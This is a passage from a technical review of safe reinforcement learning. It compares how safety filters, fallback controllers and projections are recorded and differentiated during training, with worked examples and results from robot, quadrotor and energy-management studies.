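- Filtering reduced violations to almost nothing, especially when combined with safe starting states.
- The penalty reduced violations and made the motor commands smoother.
- Safe starting states made learning much faster and raised the final return.

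Combining filtering, the penalty and safe starting states gave the highest return and the fewest violations. Agents that trained with both filtering and safe starting states reached 80 per cent of their final return in about a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed. It is therefore hard to credit the improvement to the penalty alone. Much of it came from where the episodes began, which is unrelated to how the learner records an override.

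### Comparing the four records

Earlier researchers did not agree on what to store. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed general-purpose methods with safety guarantees, and 16 of them used one of the four forms. Eight stored the proposed action with the unchanged reward, six stored it with a penalty added to the reward, and two stored the executed action. None stored both the proposed and executed actions as its standard method, although Alshiekh and colleagues had suggested doing so.

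Krasowski and colleagues then compared the forms directly. In their main task, the learner had to hold a simulated quadrotor steady in a vertical plane while random disturbances pushed it. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. Every method used the same set of safe states, so differences in the filter's strictness could not explain the results.

The table shows the results when the filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. Rewards closer to 0 are better, and the percentages are the share of steps after training in which the filter overrode an action. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, while TD3 and DQN are off-policy.

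| Algorithm | Proposed action, reward unchanged | Proposed action, penalty | Executed action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |

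Storing the executed action worked very badly for PPO. Even after training, the filter had to step in on more than 80 per cent of steps. PPO updates its policy using actions that the policy has just chosen. When the fallback's actions are recorded instead, PPO learns from choices that its policy didn't make, and nothing discourages the bad proposals. For TD3 and DQN, it made little difference which action was stored.

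With both replacement and projection, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides on average over the five algorithms. A constant penalty was enough. Recording the executed actions helped with projection but hurt with replacement. The researchers attribute this to projection changing an action less, which makes the executed action more likely to be one the policy could have chosen. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording executed actions only for off-policy algorithms. They also warn that on other tasks the penalty may need careful tuning or fail altogether.

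Another set of runs in the benchmark resembles the worked example: the filter replaced unsafe actions with those of a fixed controller that could keep the quadrotor safe. Without a penalty, the controller overrode PPO with discrete actions in 41 per cent of steps, and the score was −0.34. A penalty cut overrides to 1 per cent and raised the score to −0.19. With continuous actions, the penalty cut overrides from 27 to 8 per cent but did not improve the score, which went from −0.27 to −0.31, a difference well within the variation between runs.

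Whether masking, replacement or projection worked best also depended on the algorithm. When the learner stored proposals without a penalty, replacement with random safe actions beat projection for four of the five algorithms. Projection did better for PPO with continuous actions, and masking did best for TD3. Projection also caused many more overrides in some cases. With SAC, it overrode about half of all steps, compared with 5 per cent for replacement. Projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step and can leave almost none after a few bad proposals in a row.

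The filter was worth having no matter how its interventions were recorded for the learner. Without it, TD3 and PPO with continuous actions had violation rates of about 95 per cent after training. But PPO with discrete actions had no violations even without a filter and matched the best filtered version, so ordinary training was sometimes enough on this task. The second task, balancing a pendulum, was so easy that most combinations scored about the same.

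### Running a heating system

In *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022) tried storing both records on a larger problem. Every 15 minutes, their agent set the output of a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, a heat store and a battery. Its reward fell as energy costs rose and as the mismatch between heat supply and demand grew. The safety rule limited this mismatch to 15 per cent of demand.

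Their first method, SafeFallback, works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state and proposes settings for all the equipment.
2. A check predicts the heat output, using models trained on past data, and compares it with demand.
3. If the prediction is within the limit, the system uses the proposed settings. Otherwise it uses a simple priority rule, in which the combined heat and power unit supplies as much heat as it can and the boiler covers the rest.
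4. The learner stores the executed action with the resulting reward and next state.
5. After an override, it also stores the proposed action with the same next state and a reward reduced by 1.

The second method, GiveSafe, has no fallback policy. If the check rejects a proposal, nothing happens in the environment. The learner stores the proposal with a large negative reward (−50 or −40 in these experiments) and the current state as the next state. The agent then proposes something else, and this repeats until a proposal passes, with no limit on the number of attempts.

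GiveSafe's record improves on the usual penalised one because it does not mix the unsafe proposal with the outcome of a different action. A rejected proposal is worth the discounted value of trying again minus the penalty. In the parcel example, with a penalty of 2 and γ = 0.9, the short cut would be worth 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, which is less than the 6 from the long way. GiveSafe has no fallback action, so the agent cannot gain by making unsafe proposals to trigger one.

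The researchers trained each agent for the equivalent of 15 years and averaged five runs. They compared both methods with an agent that had no safety check and with OptLayer, an earlier projection method. Scores are relative to the score of the trained agent without a check.

| Method | Score, random actions | Score, trained | Heat mismatch, random actions | Heat mismatch, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
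| No safety check | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The trained SafeFallback agent scored 102.9 per cent, slightly more than the agent without a check. But an agent that chose at random scored 94.6 per cent with the same fallback. Most random proposals failed the check, so the priority rule ran the system most of the time. Training reduced the total cost by about 8 per cent with the fallback. It reduced the cost by about 65 per cent without a check, because the unchecked agent started from a much worse position.

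The random agents show roughly where the score came from. Rejecting unsafe proposals and trying again raised it from 35.5 to 82.8 per cent. Using the priority rule instead of trying again raised it to 94.6 per cent, and learning added the last 8.3 points. This is good evidence that a sensible rule makes a good starting point, but much weaker evidence about the best way to learn from overrides. The researchers never trained a SafeFallback agent with only one of the two records, so the second record's contribution is unknown. They also tuned the agent without a check separately. It updated its networks in batches every 2,000 steps, while the SafeFallback agent updated after every step, and this difference could account for SafeFallback's 2.9-point lead.

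In a real heating system, an agent's performance before training matters a lot. The agent without a check needed nearly two and a half simulated years to reach the score that SafeFallback had before any training, and it never brought the mismatch within the limit.

Ceusters and colleagues kept the safety rules separate from the learning algorithm so that engineers could later switch to a better algorithm without rewriting the rules. The same check also works with random agents, which learn nothing. The fallback affects learning only through the extra record. This separation does not protect against errors in the check. When the researchers replaced two of the check's prediction models with simpler equations, the random agent's costs rose by about 2 per cent and its mismatch rose from 7.0 to 7.6 per cent.

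### Treating an override as the end

An ordinary penalty is hard to set because the learner still collects whatever reward follows the override. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proposed a method, SAILR, that removes this reward. After an override, the fallback policy still steers the machine to safety, but the learner records the episode as over. The proposed action gets a reward of −1, and everything after it counts as 0.

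SAILR assumes that ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. If we rescale the parcel example to fit that range, the short cut is worth −1 whatever the reward for stopping, so the robot has nothing to gain from the fallback.

The best policy in the modified environment therefore never triggers the fallback, as long as every state has at least one action that the fallback would accept. From any state, an agent that takes only accepted actions earns at least 0 from then on, whereas an agent that triggers an override there gets −1 and nothing more. If some states have no accepted action, no finite penalty guarantees this result, because the reward collected on the way to such a state may outweigh the penalty.

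For each proposed action, the trigger estimates the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes that action and the fallback policy then takes over. It intervenes if this probability exceeds the fallback policy's own failure probability by more than a threshold η. Suppose the probability is 12 per cent after the proposed action and 10 per cent under the fallback policy. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, the agent may go ahead. A trigger that blocked every action with a risk above 5 per cent would intervene here, although the fallback policy is hardly any safer.

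Unlike the theorem by Oh and colleagues, SAILR's guarantee applies after engineers remove the fallback. Suppose that the learned policy comes within ε of the best return in the modified environment, and that the danger estimates are accurate or too cautious. Then, for any other policy π\*,

return of π\* − return of learned policy ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

failure probability of learned policy ≤ estimated failure probability of fallback policy + η / (1 − γ) + ε

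Here P is the probability that π\* would trigger the fallback. All the probabilities give less weight to later events, just as the discounted return does.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy has a 1 per cent chance of triggering the fallback, the first bound allows a loss of only 2 points plus ε. The second bound is much harder to use. A threshold of just 0.01 adds 1 to its limit on the failure probability, so it rules nothing out. Learning error loosens the bound too, and a learned policy that is half a point short of the best return adds 50 percentage points to the limit. An override lowers the learner's return by at least 1 point, so such a policy could still trigger one half the time, and without the fallback each of those cases could end in failure.

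The guarantee is therefore strong only when the threshold is tiny and learning is almost perfect. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard methods for safe reinforcement learning. It also produced policies that performed well and ran safely without the fallback.

Ending the episode makes sense if engineers plan to remove the fallback. If the fallback is permanent, the agent may give up reward it could have earned safely with the fallback's help. As with any filter that is too strict, the agent also never learns to use the safe actions that the fallback blocks, and here the loss remains after the fallback is gone. SAILR can reduce this loss by using training data to improve its danger estimates, so that the fallback steps in less often where there is no real danger.

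## Can the learner's gradients pass through the fallback?

The learner's gradients can pass through the fallback if its correction varies smoothly with the proposed action, as a projection's usually does. The learner can then compute how a change in its proposal would change the executed action. For one common class of algorithms, this makes no difference because the updates are identical to those of an agent that treats the fallback as part of its environment. For others it can help, but in the most careful comparison it did so reliably only with an added penalty, and training took 3 to 12 times as long.

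### A projection as the last layer

Training a neural network works backwards through its layers, multiplying their derivatives. A projection can therefore serve as the policy's final layer if it has a derivative.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built such a *safety layer*. It keeps a measurable quantity, such as a temperature, below a limit C, and it uses a model that is linear in the action a:

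next value ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the current value, and a small neural network predicts g(s), the effect of each part of the action. The researchers trained this network in advance on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Because the model is linear, the nearest action that respects the limit has an explicit formula:

λ = max{ 0, [c(s) + g(s) · a − C] / [g(s) · g(s)] }

executed action = a − λ g(s)

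For our parcel robot, the quantity could be the negative of the distance to the ledge, with c = −0.6, C = −0.1 and g = 1. A proposal of +0.9 then gives λ = 0.4 and an executed action of +0.5, the same projection as before.

The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. That was reasonable in the four test tasks, in which an agent moved a ball or a spaceship between walls. Over ten training runs per task, agents with the layer never broke a limit. In the spaceship tasks, they were also the only ones that learned to reach the target. Agents that instead lost reward for going near a wall still broke limits many times, at all six margins tested. The results don't show how much of the layer's benefit came from the gradients.

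*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), one of the methods in the heating comparison, handles many limits at once. It computes the projection by solving a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance subject to linear limits. The solver runs ten rounds of ordinary matrix arithmetic, so derivatives can pass back through every round. On a six-jointed robot arm, it enforced 36 joint limits and 20 collision limits and added 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step.

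The layer was differentiable, but Pham and colleagues left training through it to future work. Their best agent learned first from penalised proposals and then from the executed actions. It reached a preset reward in 3,250 episodes, compared with 5,350 for an agent without the layer. An agent that learned only from executed actions never reached that reward.

Newer software makes these layers easier to build. With cvxpylayers, a package from 2019, an engineer specifies the optimisation problem and the software computes the derivatives. It can do this by differentiating the equations that the best solution must satisfy, without retracing the solver's steps.

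### What survives the projection

For a policy that outputs one definite action, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the gradient through a projection:

∇θ J = E [ ∇θ π(s) · M(s) · ∇u Q(s, u) ]

Here π(s) is the proposed action and u is the executed one. The new factor M is the *Jacobian* of the projection, a matrix showing how much each component of the executed action changes when each component of the proposal changes. If the proposal is safe, M is the identity matrix and leaves the gradient unchanged. If the safe set has flat sides and the proposal is outside it, M = N Nᵀ, where the columns of N are unit vectors perpendicular to each other and parallel to the part of the boundary where the action lands.

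Suppose an action has two parts, (u₁, u₂), and is safe whenever u₁ is at most 1. The policy proposes (3, 0.5).

1. The nearest safe action is (1, 0.5).
2. The boundary runs in the u₂ direction, so N is the column (0, 1) and M has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).
3. Suppose the critic's gradient at the executed action is (−2, 0.4), so the return would rise if u₁ fell or u₂ rose.
4. Multiplying by M leaves (0, 0.4).

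The part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary is zero. This is correct, because changing the proposal from 3 to 2.9 has no effect on what the machine does. But changing it from 3 to 0.8 would improve the return, and the gradient doesn't reflect this.

A penalty on the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the push. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (3 − 1)² = 2, and its gradient with respect to the proposal is (2, 0). Training subtracts this gradient:

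(0, 0.4) − (2, 0) = (−2, 0.4)

The result happens to equal the critic's original gradient, but the −2 now depends only on the distance to the safe set, so it would be the same if the critic's estimates increased with u₁. The push also weakens as the proposal approaches the safe set, from −2 at u₁ = 3 to −1 at u₁ = 2 and 0 at the boundary. The penalty therefore moves the proposal only as far as the edge of the safe set, even though the critic's estimates are higher inside.

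The problem is worse at corners of the safe set. If u₂ also had to be at most 1, a proposal of (3, 2) would become (1, 1). Small changes to either part of the proposal would not change the executed action, so M would be zero and none of the critic's gradient would get through. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a projection can leave optimisation stuck indefinitely in this way. One alternative it considers is a *ray mask*, which shrinks actions towards the centre of the safe set, so that different proposals lead to different executed actions. However, a ray mask can also change actions that were already safe.

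Gros and colleagues show that leaving M out generally biases the gradient. In our example, leaving it out would help, because the full critic gradient (−2, 0.4) would move the proposal into the safe set. But with a critic gradient of (+2, 0.4), every update would push the proposal further outside for no gain, and in a neural network this could also disturb the proposals in other states.

### Safeguard the environment or the policy?

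An engineer can therefore treat a projection as part of the environment (depth 2) or as part of the policy (depth 4). Markgraf and colleagues compared the two in theory and in experiments. In the first, the critic learns the value of proposed actions. In the second, it learns the value of executed actions, and the policy's gradient passes through the projection.

They prove that the best achievable return is the same whether we treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Any policy produces the same sequence of executed actions, states and rewards in both set-ups. If one set-up had a better policy, we could match it in the other by choosing proposals that the filter maps to the same actions.

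The set-ups can still learn differently because action aliasing affects them in different places. When the filter belongs to the environment, all proposals that project to the same safe action earn the same return. An accurate critic is therefore flat perpendicular to the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*. When the filter belongs to the policy, the critic only has to evaluate safe actions, but the filter's Jacobian removes the gradient's component in that same direction. Researchers call this the *zero-gradient problem*.

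In our example, a perfect critic of proposed actions would have the gradient (0, 0.4) at (3, 0.5), the same gradient that remains after multiplying by the filter's Jacobian. But a neural network critic tends to smooth over the kink at the boundary, so some of the slope from the safe side may extend into the flat region and guide the policy back. The Jacobian always removes the gradient in that direction, so aliasing should do more harm when gradients pass through the filter.

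Markgraf and colleagues also propose a remedy, the *penalty critic*, a second network that estimates the expected total discounted penalty after a proposed action. Each step's penalty is the weighted squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. The policy follows the ordinary critic's gradient through the filter, minus the penalty critic's gradient, which does not pass through the filter. Unlike the simple distance penalty, the penalty critic accounts for overrides that an action will cause later, so it can steer the policy into the interior of the safe set.

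### Algorithms for which it makes no difference

Projection causes a problem for policies that output probabilities. On our platform, it maps every proposal above +0.5 to a single action, which receives their combined probability, and the usual gradient formula no longer works.

Gros and colleagues found a simple way around this. The gradient is

∇θ J = E [ A × ∇θ log πθ(proposed action | s) ],

where A, the *advantage*, measures how much better the executed action turned out than the policy's average in that state. The filter's Jacobian does not appear. The learner only has to use the probability of the action it proposed, not the one the machine executed. PPO broke this rule when it stored executed actions in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, and so did the robot arm that learned from corrections alone.

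Some of these algorithms, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic), have a critic that values states and not actions. They build the advantage from terms of the form

r + γ v(s′) − v(s),

where v is the estimated value of a state. Suppose the robot proposes +0.9, drives +0.5 and receives a reward of 1, and the critic values the old state at 5 and the new one at 6. With γ = 0.9, the term is 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4. No action appears in this calculation, so it doesn't matter whether we regard the filter as part of the environment or the policy.

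Markgraf and colleagues prove that every update is then identical in the two set-ups, given the same starting parameters. For these algorithms, building a differentiable filter into the policy doesn't change what the agent learns, so an engineer can save effort by using an ordinary filter.

The proof covers algorithms that follow the policy gradient directly. It does not cover PPO, which modifies the update, but the same result seems likely because PPO also uses a state-value critic and the probabilities of proposed actions. The question remains open for algorithms whose critics take an action as input, such as TD3 and SAC.

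### Results on four tasks

The experiments used TD3, which has a deterministic policy, and A2C. The four tasks were balancing a pendulum, steadying a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The researchers trained each method seven times and tested each trained agent on ten random seeds. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

The table gives average returns for TD3, where values closer to 0 are better. For the methods with a penalty, the returns are for the best of the four weights.

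| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in environment, penalty | Filter in policy | Filter in policy, distance penalty | Filter in policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, passing gradients through the filter was slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where some training runs never converged. This matches the theory. But with a penalty, in statistical tests, at least one of the two improved versions did as well as or better than the penalised environment on every task.

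The penalty critic did better than the distance penalty on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy task, where good performance and safety mostly go together and the best action often lies inside the safe set. In the navigation task, the best action usually lies on the boundary, and the simpler distance penalty did better. These comparisons somewhat favor the methods with a penalty, because the researchers picked the best weight from the same results. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 points in the navigation task.

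Agents with higher returns did not always rely less on the filter. On the energy task, the filter overrode the best agent with a penalty critic about 12 times per test, compared with 3 for the best agent with a penalised environment. On the navigation task, the penalised environment led to more overrides, with 80 compared with 44 for the distance penalty. An engineer who expects to remove the filter would need to check override counts as well as returns.

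With A2C, the two set-ups without a penalty gave identical returns on all four tasks, as the proof implies. On the navigation task, both scored −19.5, higher than any version of TD3 did. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter more than where the filter is placed.

### Gradients through a backup manoeuvre

The strongest evidence for getting the filter's gradient right comes from *SAFTER*, in which Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a robot dog to walk to a goal among obstacles. Their filter checks whether the robot could still stop safely if it followed the proposed command. Like the F-16 system, the filter predicts a backup manoeuvre, here letting the robot's speed fall to zero.

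The filter works in four steps:

1. It predicts the robot's position at 20 moments over the next 4 seconds of the backup manoeuvre.
2. It compares each position with obstacle points from 120 laser beams, which gives 2,400 safety margins, and adds margins for the present moment, the final state and the limits on speed.
3. It combines all the margins into one number using a smooth version of the minimum, which never exceeds the smallest margin.
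4. This leaves a single linear limit on the command, so the projection has an explicit formula, much like the one Dalal and colleagues used.

Cinun and Hu trained the policy with SAC. The critic evaluated executed commands, and the policy's gradient passed through the whole filter. They then repeated the training, changing only the Jacobian of the filter's projection, which they replaced with the identity matrix. This amounts to leaving out M. The filter still corrected commands in the same way.

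They tested the agents with the filter on three unfamiliar maps. The first had more obstacles than the training maps, the second had narrower passages, and the third had obstacles of new shapes and sizes and even tighter gaps. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal.

| Jacobian in training | Override penalty | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
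| Identity | Yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Exact | No | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Identity | No | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

With the wrong Jacobian, the success rate on the hardest map fell almost to zero. This is strong evidence that a designer who passes gradients through a filter must calculate them correctly. Cinun and Hu did not test an otherwise identical agent whose critic evaluated proposed commands, so the result doesn't show that passing gradients through the filter is better than treating it as part of the environment.

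The override penalty helped on all three maps with the identity matrix, but with the exact Jacobian it helped only on the easiest map and hurt on the other two. The harm may have arisen because the critic received only the executed command. As Cinun and Hu acknowledge, such a critic cannot distinguish two proposals that lead to the same command, even if their penalties differ. A penalty critic would avoid this problem because it evaluates proposals. SAC may also need a penalty less than TD3 does, because it draws its proposals at random during learning and some may fall inside the safe set, where the gradient passes through in full.

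It is unclear whether the explicit formula produced the good results. A version that enforced the same limit with a numerical solver succeeded in 99.4, 75.0 and 67.4 per cent of trials on the three maps, beating the full SAFTER method on two of them. It also learned about as fast, reaching 90 per cent success in training after 4.13 million steps, compared with 4.06 million for SAFTER. SAC without a filter needed about 44 per cent more steps than SAFTER. Cinun and Hu credit the faster learning mainly to the check on the backup manoeuvre.

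SAFTER also succeeded in 95.1 per cent of trials on the training maps with the filter switched off, compared with 99.7 per cent with it on. On a real robot with the filter on, SAFTER reached the goal in 22 of 30 trials on one layout and 23 of 30 on another. The best competing methods reached it in 19 and 5 trials respectively, although the solver version was not among them. The formal guarantee is narrower than these tests because it assumes continuous control and a simplified model of the robot, and it doesn't cover hidden or moving obstacles.

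### Discrete actions

A projection needs a continuous range of actions. If the agent chooses from a short list, there is no small change in the action to differentiate, but the probabilities still change smoothly. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, therefore put the fallback into the probabilities. They multiply the policy's probability for each action by an *advice* value from the fallback, then rescale the results to add up to 1:

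π(a | s) = πL(a | s) × πE(a | s) / Σb πL(b | s) × πE(b | s)

Here πL is the learned policy, πE is the advice, and the sum runs over all actions b. The agent draws its action from the combined policy, and the gradient also comes from that policy.

In the robot example, the five moves have probabilities of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 per cent. Advice of 1 for the four safe moves and 0 for +1 has the same effect as masking, and raises the probability of +0.5 from 20 per cent to a third. In a typical network, each move has a score that determines its probability. If the robot drives +0.5 and gets a good return, the update raises the score for +0.5 in proportion to 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and leaves the score for +1 unchanged. If the learner ignored the mask, it would raise the score for +0.5 in proportion to 0.8 and lower the score for +1 in proportion to 0.4, as though the robot had been free to choose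 the unsafe move and had decided against it.

When the fallback allows only one action, the combined probability of that action is 1 whatever the learned policy prefers, so the gradient for that step is zero. Plisnier and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a fallback that controls large parts of the environment won't disturb what the agent learns elsewhere. But the agent gets no direct signal from that step to change its proposal, just as with an abrupt switch in continuous control. Cao and colleagues note that switching at the last moment also makes gradients noisier.

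In a simulated test, a robot had to find a charging station on a table without falling off. A fallback made it turn away from the edges, and a simple docking rule helped it line up with the charger. The Actor-Advisor learned faster than an agent whose actions were simply overridden by the fallback and the docking rule. Because both agents had the same two rules, the advantage came from how the Actor-Advisor learned from them, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the fallback from that of the docking rule.

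Q-learning needs a different approach because it has no separate policy to differentiate. With continuous actions, projecting the action with the highest Q-value can give a poor result. Suppose the estimate is highest at (3, 0.5) and falls away as

Q = −(u₁ − 3)² − (u₂ − 0.5)² − (u₁ − 3)(u₂ − 0.5).

With u₁ limited to 1, projection gives (1, 0.5), which has a value of −4. The best safe action is (1, 1.5), with a value of −3. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend searching the safe actions directly for the one with the highest Q-value, which is the continuous version of masking unsafe actions before taking the maximum.

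### Convex sets, models and computing time

The analysis by Markgraf and colleagues assumes that the safe set is *convex*, meaning that every action on a straight line between two safe actions is also safe. Many real safe sets are not convex. For example, a robot heading for a pillar can safely steer left or right but not go straight. As its proposed action crosses the middle, the nearest safe action jumps from one side to the other, and the gradient on one side contains no information about the other. Engineers often use a convex part of the safe set instead, such as steering left only, but the filter then rejects some safe actions.

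The designer also needs to know how the action affects safety. Pham and colleagues generated their joint limits automatically from files that describe the robot, and outlined its links by hand for the collision limits. Dalal and colleagues learned from data how actions affect safety. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a more demanding approach, which requires the machine's equations of motion because it simulates the machine and its filter together over many steps and differentiates the total cost.

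*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) offers two ways to build the projection from a learned estimate of danger. The first uses a differentiable model to predict the next state, but it can correct actions in an inconsistent direction if the model doesn't match the machine. The second estimates the danger of each action directly, so the projection needs no model, though uncertainty in the training data can still affect it.

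Computing time depends heavily on the form of the filter. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, passing TD3's gradients through the filter made training about 4 times slower in the navigation task, 6 times slower on the pendulum, and 12 times slower on the quadrotor and the energy task. The researchers used cvxpylayers and expect newer software to reduce the gap. SAFTER's explicit formula took 2.5 milliseconds per command, compared with 5.7 for the solver version and 30.5 for a solver that handled every safety margin separately. For a batch of 100 commands, the times were 2.5, 7.1 and about 2,500 milliseconds.

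Zhang and colleagues train a network to imitate the projection instead of solving it during operation. At first, the network leaves actions almost unchanged. Training then favors small corrections while increasingly penalizing actions that are unsafe according to the danger estimate. This makes the filter practical for machines with many joints, but the corrections are approximate, so a corrected action can still fall outside the estimated safe set.

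## Can the fallback and the sense of danger be learned along with the task?

An agent can learn a task, a fallback policy and an estimate of danger at the same time, and in simulation this can work well. A humanoid robot with 29 joints that learned this way stayed out of a forbidden area in 99.95 per cent of walking trials. But an agent that starts with no knowledge of danger has to learn from failures, so these methods can protect a real machine throughout training only if engineers supply something in advance, such as an accurate model or a simple working fallback.

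### One policy with a limit on cost

The main alternative has no separate fallback. The environment reports a cost, for instance 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and a single policy learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost within a limit d. The *Lagrangian* method turns the limit into a price λ for each unit of cost. The policy learns to maximise

return − λ × (cost − d),

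and after each batch of experience the algorithm adjusts the price, with a step size η:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η × (measured cost − d) }

Suppose our parcel robot may fall on at most 1 per cent of trips. A short cut earns 2 more reward than the long way but carries a 2 per cent risk of a fall. At λ = 50, the expected penalty for that risk is only 1, so the robot always takes the short cut and exceeds the limit, which makes λ rise. Once λ passes 100, the robot switches to the long way and λ starts to decrease.

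The best policy within the limit takes the short cut on a random half of all trips. Because a limit on average cost allows accidents up to a set rate, this policy can meet the limit exactly and still send the robot off the ledge about once in every 100 trips for as long as it runs.

A stricter limit on the failure rate allows fewer failures but is harder to check. If steps are independent, engineers need about 6,000 steps without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, and about 3 million to be as confident that it is below 1 in a million.

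Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, takes small steps instead of adjusting a penalty weight. Before each update, it approximates how return and cost would change for policies close to the current one, then picks the update with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. The limit still applies only on average, and each update requires the approximate inverse of a very large matrix. This makes CPO impractical for large networks that process images, according to *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022).

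### A second policy that edits the first

Yu and colleagues divide the work between two policies. One proposes an action that maximises reward. The other, the *safety editor*, receives the state and the proposal and outputs a correction:

executed action = proposed action + 2 × correction,

clipped to the permitted range. If our robot proposes +0.9 and the correction is −0.2, it drives +0.5. The factor of 2 allows the editor to reach any action from any proposal.

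The editor learns to reduce expected future cost, weighted by λ, while losing as little task value as possible. It measures that loss as

max{ 0, Q(s, proposed action) − Q(s, executed action) }.

A projection always chooses the nearest safe action, whereas the editor can choose a distant one if it is just as good for the task. In a simulated race with obstacles on the track, agents made almost no progress when their editor minimised the distance from the original action instead. This change made little difference in navigation tasks.

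Yu and colleagues tested the editor on 12 navigation tasks and 2 racing tasks, with a target of at most one violation per 2,000 steps. They scored each agent by comparing its task performance with that of an unconstrained agent, and lowered the score if the agent exceeded the target. The editor scored 1.10 on average, compared with 0.67 for a single policy trained by the Lagrangian method. That policy's network was twice the usual size, so the extra capacity of a second network does not explain the editor's gain. On some tasks the editor had up to 200 times fewer violations than the unconstrained agent, with similar success. But λ still controls the editor's caution, so its target also limits only the average rate of violations.

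### Why discounting misleads a safety critic

The editor depends on a *safety critic*, a learned estimate of the chance or cost of failure after an action. Many safety critics use the same discounted update as ordinary Q-learning, which makes distant failures look harmless. With a discount of 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen 50 steps ahead counts as 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A 1 per cent chance of failing immediately counts as 0.01, so the critic rates it about twice as dangerous.

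For a machine that acts ten times a second, 50 steps is only five seconds. With a discount of 0.99, certain failure 50 steps ahead counts as 0.6, but certain failure 500 steps ahead still counts as less than 0.01.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, cancel the discount by making the penalty grow over time. Their safety critic receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each safe step, with higher rewards further from danger. Entering an unsafe state at step t earns

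−1 / [ γᵗ (1 − γ) ].

With γ = 0.9, the reward for failing at step 50 is about −1,940, which discounts to exactly −10 at the start. The safe steps before it can add at most 9.95, so the total is always negative. A state from which the agent can stay safe has a positive total, so in theory a threshold of 0 separates recoverable states from those where failure is unavoidable.

In this example the margin may be only 0.05, which a small error in the critic could erase. Sue and colleagues therefore raise the threshold until the filter works well. For a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, they used a threshold of about 67 instead of 0. The penalty also grows without limit, so the method needs episodes with a fixed maximum length.

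### From Recovery RL to RECREG

Recovery RL, published by Thananjeyan and colleagues in 2021, learns a task policy, a fallback policy and a safety critic. The critic learns from recorded data before the agent starts exploring. If its risk estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the fallback policy acts instead. The task policy learns from its proposed actions as though the fallback were part of the environment.

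Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, point out that the critic estimates the danger of continuing with the usual mixture of task policy and fallback, so a poor task policy can make a recoverable state look unrecoverable. Suppose our robot proposes +0.4 near the ledge. Its risk of falling would be 0.1 per cent if it always stopped afterwards, but 5 per cent if its half-trained policy carried on. With a threshold of 1 per cent, Recovery RL would block the action. RECREG would allow it, because it calculates the risk as if the fallback policy took over after the proposed action.

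At each step, RECREG works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm estimates the probability of ever breaking the safety rule if the agent takes this action and the fallback policy controls every later step.
3. If the probability is below the step's allowance, εₜ, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy acts, and the learner records the rejected proposal as worth 0.
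4. The learner uses the executed action and its outcome to update the task values and the fallback policy. If it has no exact model, it also updates its estimate of risk.

The fallback policy learns from a penalty of 1 for failure, and the discount applies only after a failure. A failure therefore counts the same whether it comes after 5 steps or 500, so minimising the penalty is the same as minimising the probability of failure.

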